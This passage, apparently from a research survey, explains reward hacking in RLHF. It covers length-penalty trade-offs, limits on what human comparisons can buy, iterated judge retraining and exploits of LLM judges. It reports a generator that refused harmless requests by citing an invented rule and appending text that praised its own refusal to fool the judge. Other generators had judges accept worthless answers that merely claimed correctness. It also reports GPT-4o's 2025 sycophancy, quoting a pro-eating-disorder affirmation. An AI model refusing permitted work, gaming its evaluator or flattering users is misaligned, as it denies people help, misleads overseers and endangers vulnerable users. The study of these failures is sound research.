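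Developers can game the correction as well. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only the best ones at full length. The regression attributed the short answers' poor results to their length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length term reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

### When shorter reasoning costs accuracy

Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before answering, and these steps can account for most of the tokens. Their training often uses a fixed check of the final answer, which makes it easier to measure how much accuracy they lose when they write shorter responses.

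*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common reward that gives 1 − γ × length for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. It reports that simply combining correctness and length this way often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. With γ = 0.0005, for example, a correct 400-token answer gets 0.8 and a correct 1,200-token answer gets 0.4. If a group contains seven of the first and one of the second, the long answer's reward is below the group average of 0.75, so the update makes that answer less probable even though it is correct.

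*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) measured a severe case with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A correct answer received a reward of 1, and every answer, right or wrong, lost 0.005 per token. After 50 training steps, the average answer to a school maths problem had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

The optimisation worked as the formula required. Average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.21, because saving 49 tokens added 0.245 and the lost accuracy subtracted only 0.183. At this setting, two tokens counted as much as one percentage point of accuracy. A smaller length penalty might have removed less of the useful reasoning.

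A more selective penalty can avoid this loss. The method in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each reasoning step raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer, then puts most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least. Reasoning became 64.3% shorter on average, while accuracy improved by 5.7% relative to the base model. However, the method requires a known correct answer, which open-ended chatbot requests usually don't have.

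### Drift that adds no tokens

Token costs limit drift only when drift makes answers longer. A flattering reply costs the same as a frank reply of equal length. An invented fact can cost less than a checked one, since Anthropic charges $10 per thousand web searches on top of the tokens. Drift can also shorten answers, as it did with the summarisers that Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded for factual accuracy, and so save an operator money.

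Growing length is still a useful warning because it is easy to measure and often accompanies other kinds of reward hacking. Chen and colleagues used it as an indicator for this reason. Penalising length makes the warning less informative, while the model can still earn reward by exploiting flaws in the judge that are unrelated to length.

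## How many human comparisons a given amount of optimisation needs

More human comparisons can reduce many of the judge's errors at once, whereas a length correction removes only one. Gao and colleagues found that reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a clearly better score. But they found no simple formula relating quality to the number of comparisons.

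In 2026, Aouad and colleagues asked how much true quality a developer can gain by fitting the judge to M human comparisons and letting the generator move at most K nats from the reference model.

### The limit and where it comes from

Their theory assumes a fixed pool of possible answers, in which each answer's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer has a chance p of being relevant to a given prompt. Somebody picks M pairs of answers, without knowing their quality or which prompt will come, and records the better answer in each pair. Aouad and colleagues proved that, whatever method the developer uses to learn from these records,

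gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The gain is the average quality of the generator's answers minus the average for the reference model, and min{ } means the smaller of the two quantities. If p is 1% and M is 10,000, then ln(1 + 2pM) is 5.3. With a divergence limit of 2 nats, the generator can gain at most 2σ. With a limit of 20 nats, it can gain at most 3.3σ, because the bound set by the number of comparisons is then the smaller of the two.

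The part of the formula containing K would apply even if the judge were perfect. The quality of the reference model's answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and shifting the whole curve upwards raises the average by δ with the least divergence. This takes δ²/(2σ²) nats, so K nats allow a rise of at most σ√(2K), and doubling the rise takes four times the divergence.

The part with M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The records contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. Even a developer who knew the exact quality of every compared answer could only pick the best relevant one, and the best of N normal draws averages no more than σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula counts the option of ignoring the records and giving an ordinary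 answer.

Aouad and colleagues also found a method that compares every pair among about √(2M) answers to rank them completely. With 10,000 comparisons, that covers 141 answers. The generator then favours the highest-ranked answers that suit the prompt. When M and K are both large, this achieves at least about 70% of the limit. Occasional wrong labels don't change the result for large M, because each answer takes part in many comparisons and the errors average out.

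### Matching the divergence to the data

The two parts of the formula are equal when the divergence K is ln(1 + 2pM). A developer who stops well short of this point doesn't make full use of the comparisons. Moving the generator beyond it can't raise the limit, and the judge's errors may start to lower quality. K should therefore grow like the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons, so each further nat needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

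The rule doesn't give a starting value for K, because nobody knows p for a real judge. It also doesn't describe the damage from making K too large, because the limit levels off as K grows, whereas measured quality often falls.

The theory also leaves out generalisation, which is most of what makes a reward model useful. A real reward model learns general features of good answers and applies them to answers that nobody has compared. This is impossible in the simplified model, because each answer's quality is independent of every other's. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others, but experiments are needed to test whether their formula describes real judges.

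### A test with up to 300,000 comparisons

Their gold judge was a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each of 1,000 prompts, it compared 300 pairs of answers written by a 4-billion-parameter chat model. The researchers fitted reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with each reward model on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

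This peak rose steadily with the number of comparisons. The table shows how well four formulas, each with the same two adjustable constants, fitted the rise, measured by R², where 1 is a perfect fit. In the runs with noisy labels, the gold judge picked the better answer only with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

| Reward model and labels | √ln M | ln M | √M | M |
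|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it doesn't settle whether √ln M or ln M is right. With exact labels, √ln M fitted significantly better for the two larger reward models, but the difference was negligible for the smallest. With noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest model and √ln M slightly better for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range because, if they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. Either way, each new batch of comparisons has to be several times larger than the last to bring a similar improvement.

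The researchers increased M by adding prompts. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand, so the curve combines the effects of more comparisons and more varied prompts. A developer who collected one comparison on each of 300,000 prompts might see a different curve.

### What the comparisons cost

Published prices for a human comparison of ordinary text run from about 10 to 90 US cents. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates 67 cents for a pair of Reddit summaries, based on 304 words of reading at Google Cloud's list price of 11 cents per 50 words. The estimate excludes annotator training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 10 to 70 cents and ten seconds to five minutes per pair. In *HRLAIF* (2024), a pair cost ¥6.3, or about 90 cents, but three people judged it.

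*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes a project that paid crowd workers $18 an hour and spent $1,000 on 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings of single answers. That is an average of 17 cents per judgement, which pays for about half a minute of work.

The next table uses 67 cents, towards the upper end of the range.

| Comparisons, M | √ln M, relative to 600 comparisons | Expense |
|---|---|---|
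| 600 | 1.00 | $402 |
| 4,800 | 1.15 | $3,216 |
| 38,400 | 1.28 | $25,728 |
| 300,000 | 1.40 | $201,000 |
| 2,400,000 | 1.52 | $1,608,000 |

Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √ln M by about 40%. The measured gain may not rise by exactly 40%, because the fitted curves also include a constant.

Under the rule for K, the next nat after 300,000 comparisons would cost about $345,000, and the one after that $939,000. The number of samples in best-of-n grows at the same rate. Those samples add to the cost of every request, whereas the developer buys the comparisons once and can spread their cost over all users.

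A large AI company can easily afford $201,000, so time may be a tighter limit. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week. At that rate, 300,000 comparisons would take two to three years. Specialist work is also far more expensive. If an expert earns an assumed $200 an hour and needs ten minutes per pair, each comparison costs $33, and 300,000 would cost $10 million.

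These calculations extend the results of Aouad and colleagues to situations they didn't test. No people supplied labels. The errors in the noisy labels were random, so more data can average them out. But labellers who favour copied sentences or long answers make the same error repeatedly, and a judge trained on more of their labels would learn that error more accurately.

The researchers also didn't train a generator. They approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting the 8,192 samples as the penalised optimum would, and the results were similar. But best-of-8,192 reaches only about 8 nats, and reinforcement learning often goes much further.

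### Comparing the answers that the generator writes now

Aouad and colleagues fixed their pairs before optimisation began. A developer can instead collect comparisons on the generator's latest answers, where the judge is more likely to be wrong. Meta did this before each new round of tuning its Llama 2 chat models, with annotators working in weekly batches. According to *Llama 2* (2023), a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade without such comparisons.

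Anthropic tested the idea with crowd workers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they blamed on a shortage of high-scoring answers in the data. So they trained the best generator they could, asked crowd workers to compare its answers, added these comparisons to the old ones, and fitted new reward models. They then trained new generators and repeated the process. Because reinforcement learning makes a generator's answers less varied, they collected data from several saved versions at once.

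An experiment with two 52-billion-parameter generators, trained with the same settings, separated the effect of fresh data from that of more data. One generator's judge had learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. The other's had learned from the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the early models, from best-of-n and from generators already trained by reinforcement learning. Crowd workers clearly preferred the generator trained against the second judge, so the improvement came from which answers people had compared.

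But fresh comparisons are harder to learn from. The final reward model correctly predicted people's choices on 74% of pairs from the early models, 70% from best-of-n and 67% from the trained generators. As answers improve, the differences between them get smaller. Even after these rounds, crowd workers' ratings of the generators didn't match the reward models' predictions.

Even a large set of comparisons can lack examples of very good replies, as happened earlier in the same project. To find weaknesses, Bai and colleagues asked crowd workers to provoke harmful replies and choose the more harmful of two. The resulting 42,000 comparisons contained much about what to avoid but little about what a very good reply to a harmful request looks like. Generators trained on this data gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed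 displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by training on more prompts about helpfulness, and concluded that in future they should ask workers to choose the best reply.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how the benefit changes from round to round, which Anthropic's comparison of two datasets didn't do. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold judge in place of people. In each of four rounds, the current generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold judge picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then fitted a new 70-million-parameter reward model and trained a 410-million-parameter generator against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

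In the first round, the gold score dropped sharply beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. When each new generator started from the original reference model, the score in the fourth round stayed positive even at high divergence. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Fitting each new judge to all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. This judge had four times as much data by the last round, so its improvement doesn't show that fresh data is better than old data. A version that fitted each judge only to the latest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, also prevented the collapse. This evidence is cleaner, and although it comes from only four random seeds, it agrees with Anthropic's result.

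Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the reward models from all the rounds. When the reward models were small, this worked no better than using the latest one alone. At 160 million parameters, methods that combined several reward models did considerably better and came close to the results from pooled data.

Results depended heavily on where each new generator's training started. When the researchers continued from the previous round's generator instead of the reference model, the generator over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Blending the weights of the old and new generators helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs. A better judge therefore doesn't necessarily undo existing drift, and a developer may have to discard the previous round's training.

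Gao and colleagues' formula for training in stages, with a new judge at each stage, assumes that each stage continues from the last, which is the approach that failed here. The failure doesn't disprove the formula, because the benefit it predicts comes from keeping each stage short, whereas Wolf's generators trained well past their peak in the early rounds. Wolf and colleagues recommend stopping early when a new round continues from an old generator.

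Human labels for the whole experiment would have cost only $2,680, for four rounds of 1,000 comparisons at 67 cents each. Each run of four rounds took about 35 hours of training on a single GPU. Fitting each judge to all the data so far adds to this, because the dataset grows with every round.

### Repeated rounds in a product

Meta used a similar cycle for the user-created chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks. For each version, the team collected new comparisons, refitted the reward models and trained a new chat model. They discarded pairs in which the answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward models wouldn't learn to favour those features.

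The team tested eight versions after the public launch by giving each to randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement over the baseline. The tests can't separate the effect of fresh comparisons from the many other changes between versions, and people may talk longer with a chatbot without thinking its answers are better.

### Choosing the most informative pairs

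If fresh comparisons are more useful than old ones, a developer might update the judge after every small batch. Google DeepMind tried this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). A 9-billion-parameter generator answered 64 prompts at a time, and a much larger reward model chose between pairs of answers in place of people. The researchers then updated both the judge and the generator. Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse after a number of batches, but adding a small positive amount to every reward signal prevented this in their runs.

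The researchers also selected which answers to compare. The generator wrote sixteen answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the judge each predicted which answer in a pair would win, and the researchers chose the pair on which these predictions varied most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", because the judge could learn from a choice between them.

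With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched the win rate of ordinary training with 200,000. At 67 cents per comparison, the labels would cost less than $13,400 instead of $134,000. The same large reward model supplied the labels and measured the win rates, so the experiment couldn't detect any errors in that model.

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million comparisons would match a billion under ordinary training, extrapolating to 5,000 times the largest dataset they used. Quality grows slowly with more data under ordinary training, which helps explain such large ratios. If gains were exactly proportional to √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, a method that gained 10% more quality from 300,000 comparisons would match ordinary training with 4.2 million, or 14 times as many.

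The method would also be harder to organise with human labellers, because collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 means waiting for people about 310 times during training. The developer would have to keep labellers available throughout the run or leave expensive hardware idle while they work, and either would reduce the saving.

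## Language models as judges: which flaws a generator finds, and what a better judge costs

A developer can improve a reward model with more comparisons or replace it with an LLM judge. If the judge already follows instructions, it needs few or no new comparisons, because the developer can describe a good answer in words.

### How a written verdict becomes a reward

When a task has a known solution, the judge usually compares the generator's final answer with the correct one. The reward is 1 if it judges that they match and 0 if not. Unlike a simple program, the judge can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form.

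Open-ended tasks need a finer scale. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had their judges score answers from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, if a judge gives a 7 a probability of 60% and an 8 a probability of 40%, the reward is 7.4.

Another common method uses a rubric, in which each criterion has a weight. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the total weight of those criteria divided by the sum of all positive weights. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and third criteria gets 0.7. If the rubric also gives a dangerous error a weight of −4, the same answer gets 0.3 if it contains that error.

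More accurate verdicts don't always train a better generator. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced yes-or-no verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. The larger of their two judges then agreed less often with labels from three stronger models, but generators trained on its ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons.

The likely reason is that ratings produced fewer ties. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt, so a group with identical rewards gives no training signal. Many of the improvements were small, such as a rise from 0.158 to 0.164 on a medical benchmark.

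An LLM judge can also have different flaws from a reward model. The reward models in earlier sections mostly had gradual preferences, such as a slightly higher score for each extra word. An LLM judge can have these too, but the answer is part of its prompt, so text in the answer can change how it grades. Some judges accept answers that claim to be correct but contain no solution.

An answer of this kind gets as much reward as a real solution, and because it doesn't depend on the question, it may work on most prompts. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, the wrong answers that spread were the ones the checker accepted on every problem.

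### Exposure: how often training rewards a flaw

A developer can look for such flaws by giving the judge worthless answers and counting how many it accepts. But training can reinforce a pattern only if the generator sometimes writes it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

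Suppose a generator writes 256 answers per training step. Pattern A appears in 2% of them, and the judge accepts it 61% of the time. Pattern B appears in 1%, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Each step then rewards A about 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 times and B about 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 2.3 times. B would look more dangerous in a test of the judge alone, but training should reinforce A first, and A will be rewarded more often as it becomes more common.

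Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with whole-number answers. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. A program hidden from the generator checked which answers were correct. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer, from meaningless characters to unsupported claims of correctness.

The original generator almost never wrote these patterns, which appeared in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers. The researchers therefore trained it to write them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with worthless ones. They trained three versions of the generator and varied each pattern's share of the examples across them, so that every pattern appeared at 0.3%, 1.2% and 4%. This changed how often the generator wrote a pattern without changing how often a given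 judge accepted it.

Before training, the researchers tested the patterns on seven judges, using 471 problems, and sampled each starting generator to see how often it wrote them. They then did 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Of these, 33 had planted patterns, 21 on hard problems and 12 on easy ones, and three were controls with nothing planted. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when its share of test answers, counting only wrong ones that the judge accepted, rose by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

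Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in all of them the pattern with the highest exposure was the first to take off. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was first in only six runs, and the pattern that the generator wrote most often was first in only two. In five runs, the first pattern to take off was neither of these.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread rapidly, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation. The fitted relationship predicts that exploitation of pattern A would start at about step 87.

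The researchers then ran a stricter test with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of the simpler measures predicted different patterns would be exploited first. Exposure was correct in all six runs. Exploitation began within the range of steps recorded beforehand, but about a third earlier than the central estimate.

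A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether generators would exploit it. One judge had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) of 97.9%, and generators exploited it in all three hard-problem runs. The model it was built from scored 93.3%, but generators exploited it in only one run of three. The more accurate judge accepted two of the worthless patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the other accepted them on 13% and 37%. Ordinary answers contain few of these patterns, so an ordinary accuracy test hardly measures whether a judge accepts them.

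Larger judges weren't always safer either. A judge with half a billion parameters accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no generator exploited it. A 35-billion-parameter judge released in 2026 accepted one of the patterns on 85% of problems. At least for known patterns on maths problems, testing several small judges may be more useful than using a large one.

### Why the exploits appeared only on hard problems

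All the exploitation happened on problems that the original generator had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and none on problems it had solved five to seven times. One likely reason is that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. An accepted answer therefore gets a normalised reward of 2.47 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only 0.54 if the judge accepts six.

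On a hard problem, a worthless answer that the judge wrongly rewards may be the only one in its group to get a reward, so the update reinforces it strongly. Lyu and colleagues estimate that early in training, such an answer had about 2.6 times as much effect on hard problems as on easy ones.

To spread, a pattern also has to be accepted more often than the generator's other answers. The vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems, so a pattern with a 61% acceptance rate was far above average. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67% of all answers, so the same pattern would have had no advantage. Some patterns in the easy runs had exposures as high as 9.4 and still didn't spread.

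This could be a problem for a developer who moves to harder questions as the generator improves, because each successful exploit would then count for more. But the hard and easy problems in this experiment came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

### Blocking one pattern, and the limits of the prediction

A developer who finds a dangerous pattern can write a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, blocking one pattern in each with such a rule. In two runs they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the pattern that had appeared first in the original runs still appeared first. In the other two they blocked the pattern that had appeared first, and another replaced it, delaying the first exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

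Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern in three of these four runs. It failed in the fourth because the judge accepted the predicted pattern only slightly more often than it accepted an average answer.

Exposure describes the starting generator, so it doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. Suppose pattern A comes to make up nearly every answer. The average acceptance rate is then about 61%, so B, at 90%, can gain on A if the generator still writes B. Two of the runs used a pair of patterns with these acceptance rates. In one, B began to spread rapidly 20 steps after A did and had replaced it by step 300. In the other, B had already disappeared from the outputs, and A remained dominant.

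The three control runs, with nothing planted, showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Even if a judge had accepted every worthless answer that the original generator wrote, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times too low. Extending the timing formula to that exposure gives an estimate of more than 10,000 steps before exploitation, but nobody has tested the formula outside the range of the data.

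The results are therefore useful for predicting which planted flaw a small generator will exploit first, but not very useful for estimating how often flaws would emerge unaided. A larger generator might write answers that exploit these flaws more often, or find patterns outside the 14 kinds. Fine-tuning data could also introduce such answers by accident. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 1% share of reward-hacking examples was enough to make the behaviour return during reinforcement learning.

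### Judges that reason before they score

A judge might be harder to fool if it wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. Liu and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately, and others first wrote out their reasoning, having been trained to imitate the gold judge's.

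On a fixed set of answers, the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge about equally well. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately reached 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9.

They had very different effects in training. Most generators trained against the judges that scored immediately eventually earned close to the maximum of 9, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, as in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments. A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall at any of four strengths between 0.001 and 0.1. Giving the judge a rubric that the gold judge had written for each prompt didn't prevent it either.

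The gold score kept rising for models trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By that measure alone, the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

The generator based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. It cited an invented rule that forbade the request, then added text that assessed the refusal as correct. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn it about such answers, but it still failed to detect them.

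The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1. On its creative-writing questions, the generator scored about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which put it above several much stronger models. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that an unrelated judge would not have. The generators based on two Qwen models did less well on this benchmark.

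The smaller reasoning judges may have learned the gold judge's mistakes by imitating its reasoning, so that both overrated the same answers. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without the gold judge's reasoning to imitate, the generators over-optimised in the usual way and the gold score fell. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

Whatever the cause, this is a clear case of a gold judge recording an improvement where a person would have seen a failure.

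### Adding penalties as new habits appear

A developer can correct a judge's flaws during training instead of trying to build a judge without any. In *Dynalize*, a method from the health company Sword Health, a reward model remains the main judge, and a language model looks for habits that the reward model seems to favour. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on two tasks, replying to people in counselling and writing short stories.

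Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, with their scores and a note of which ones training will reinforce. It looks for bad habits among the reinforced answers and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller LLM judge then checks every new answer against the list, and each habit it finds lowers the reward by 0.5. An answer the reward model scores at 1.4 ends up with 0.4 if it shows two of the habits, so an answer that scores 0.9 and shows none of them beats it. The method drops a penalty once the sampled answers no longer trigger it.

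The table compares 200 steps of training with and without the penalties. The late score is the average over checkpoints between steps 150 and 200.

| Task and scale | Reward model alone, best | Reward model alone, late | With penalties, best | With penalties, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1–6) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories (0–100) | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalties reduced the late decline and improved the best result, but the reward model gave higher scores to the generators trained without penalties.

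Without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt, and about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay". With penalties, the "Okay" habit grew just as fast at first and fell only after the list included a penalty for it. The method therefore can't prevent a habit from starting, because the language model can detect it only after it appears in several answers.

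Many of the 20 penalties in the counselling run were for behaviour that would be harmless in a single reply, such as asking two questions at once. A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect that the generator does the same thing in most conversations. Baldo and colleagues therefore also trained the generator on exchanges of up to four replies, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context. Training on the reward model alone still led to a decline.

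No people rated these results. The language model that proposed the penalties also scored both benchmarks, which might have favoured the method. But when two other language models scored the same counselling conversations, the gaps were at least as large.

### Retraining on the habits did not prevent new ones

Baldo and colleagues also used the list of habits to try to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs of counselling replies in which the better reply triggered no penalty and the worse one triggered at least one. They added these pairs to roughly 30,000 existing training examples, fitted a new reward model to the combined set, and trained a new generator against it.

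The benchmark score rose, then fell again while the new reward model's score kept rising. When the researchers ran *Dynalize* with the new reward model, most of the penalties it produced differed from the earlier ones. This suggests the generator had shifted to habits that the new pairs didn't cover.

The two reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, at 78.5% and 78.6%. The better replies in the new pairs also had to score highly with the old reward model, so the pairs may have preserved some of its other biases. There was only one round of retraining, whereas Wolf and colleagues found that most of their methods kept improving until the third round.

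### Rubrics that change with the generator

A fixed rubric can stop being useful when the generator improves, because all eight of its answers to a prompt may then meet every criterion and get the same reward. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a judge that reads the eight answers and then writes criteria to tell them apart. A second model checks each answer against the criteria.

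The developer trains the rubric writer to find criteria that some answers meet and others don't. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the reward is v × (1 − v), which is 0.25 when four of the eight answers meet it and zero when all of them do. This reward alone would also encourage irrelevant distinctions, and it would not show whether the answers that meet a criterion are better or worse than the rest. The developer therefore also rewards the writer when its criteria put a separate set of already ranked answers in the right order.

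Training with an 8-billion-parameter rubric writer raised the generator's win rate on AlpacaEval from 38.5% to 67.1%. Rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model that had not seen the answers raised it to only 58.5%. In a second round of training, an updated rubric writer produced a better generator on four benchmarks than the first-round writer did.

This supports updating the judge, but it doesn't directly test whether doing so protects against reward hacking. Other LLM judges scored the benchmarks, and the experiments didn't test for a later decline in quality. The rubric writer also reads the generator's answers, so text in them might influence the criteria. WeChat now uses a model trained this way for AI answers in its search service, where searches and time spent rose in a test with users. As with Meta's chat characters, higher engagement doesn't show that the answers are better.

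### What each remedy adds to the computation

Testing the judge and the generator before training takes the least compute of these remedies. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers for each starting generator and set of problems, about 5% as many as one training run produces. Trying 14 patterns on 471 problems takes 6,594 verdicts per judge. All the audits together took about 12 hours on one modest GPU. This work grows with the number of patterns and judges, but not with the length of the training run. A rule that blocks a known pattern adds almost no compute.

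Reasoning judges need far more computation. The 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 982 tokens before each score, while an ordinary judge writes only the score. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train the generator and another 32 to run the judge. A full run lasted about 120 hours, so the judge added around 3,840 GPU-hours and doubled the run's total. Their reported training times suggest that preparing the judge took roughly another 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours. Judges that reasoned in about 200 tokens needed less computation, but the generators trained against them got lower gold scores on average.

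Some judges compare answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for eight answers and 120 for sixteen, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of answers. In the same study, training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware, and the generator again learned to produce answers that fooled the judge.

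Rubrics can also multiply the number of judge calls. Judging eight answers against ten criteria takes 80 calls if the judge checks each criterion separately, or eight longer calls if it checks all ten at once.

*Dynalize* does this with its penalties. Each step produces 512 answers, so the smaller judge reads about 102,000 over 200 steps, and each check takes longer as the list of penalties grows. The large model that proposes penalties runs only about 40 times, in the background, so the developer can use a more capable one.

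For changing rubrics, *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* compares the total GPU-hours needed to train the same 8-billion-parameter generator with different sources of reward.

| Source of reward | GPU-hours relative to a fixed rule |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 1.0 |
| 27B reward model | 2.2 |
| 70B reward model | 2.4 |
| Rubrics written in advance by a 235B model | 2.5, plus writing the rubrics |
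| Rubrics written during training by an 8B model | 3.0 |
| 70B reward model that reads all eight answers | 3.5 |

The paper describes its method as less expensive than using larger reward models or rubric writers. In GPU-hours, this is true only of the last row of the table. The method needs fewer GPUs at a time than the 70-billion-parameter reward models, because the generator, the rubric writer and the checking model can run one after another on the same hardware. But this makes each step slower, and the table covers only the generator's training, so it leaves out the compute for updating the rubric writer between rounds.

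## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025: drift that people noticed after release

A developer can correct a fault in a model only after someone notices it. OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT endorse nearly anything users told it. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

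### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of two post-mortems, gives the dates. OpenAI began releasing the new GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

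According to OpenAI, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which somebody pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

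About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in ten thousand of them had asked the new model to approve of something dangerous, that would have been 50,000 people. When a developer relies on the public to notice drift, users bear most of the harm, which grows with the number of users and the days until the developer withdraws the model.

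### How the reward had changed

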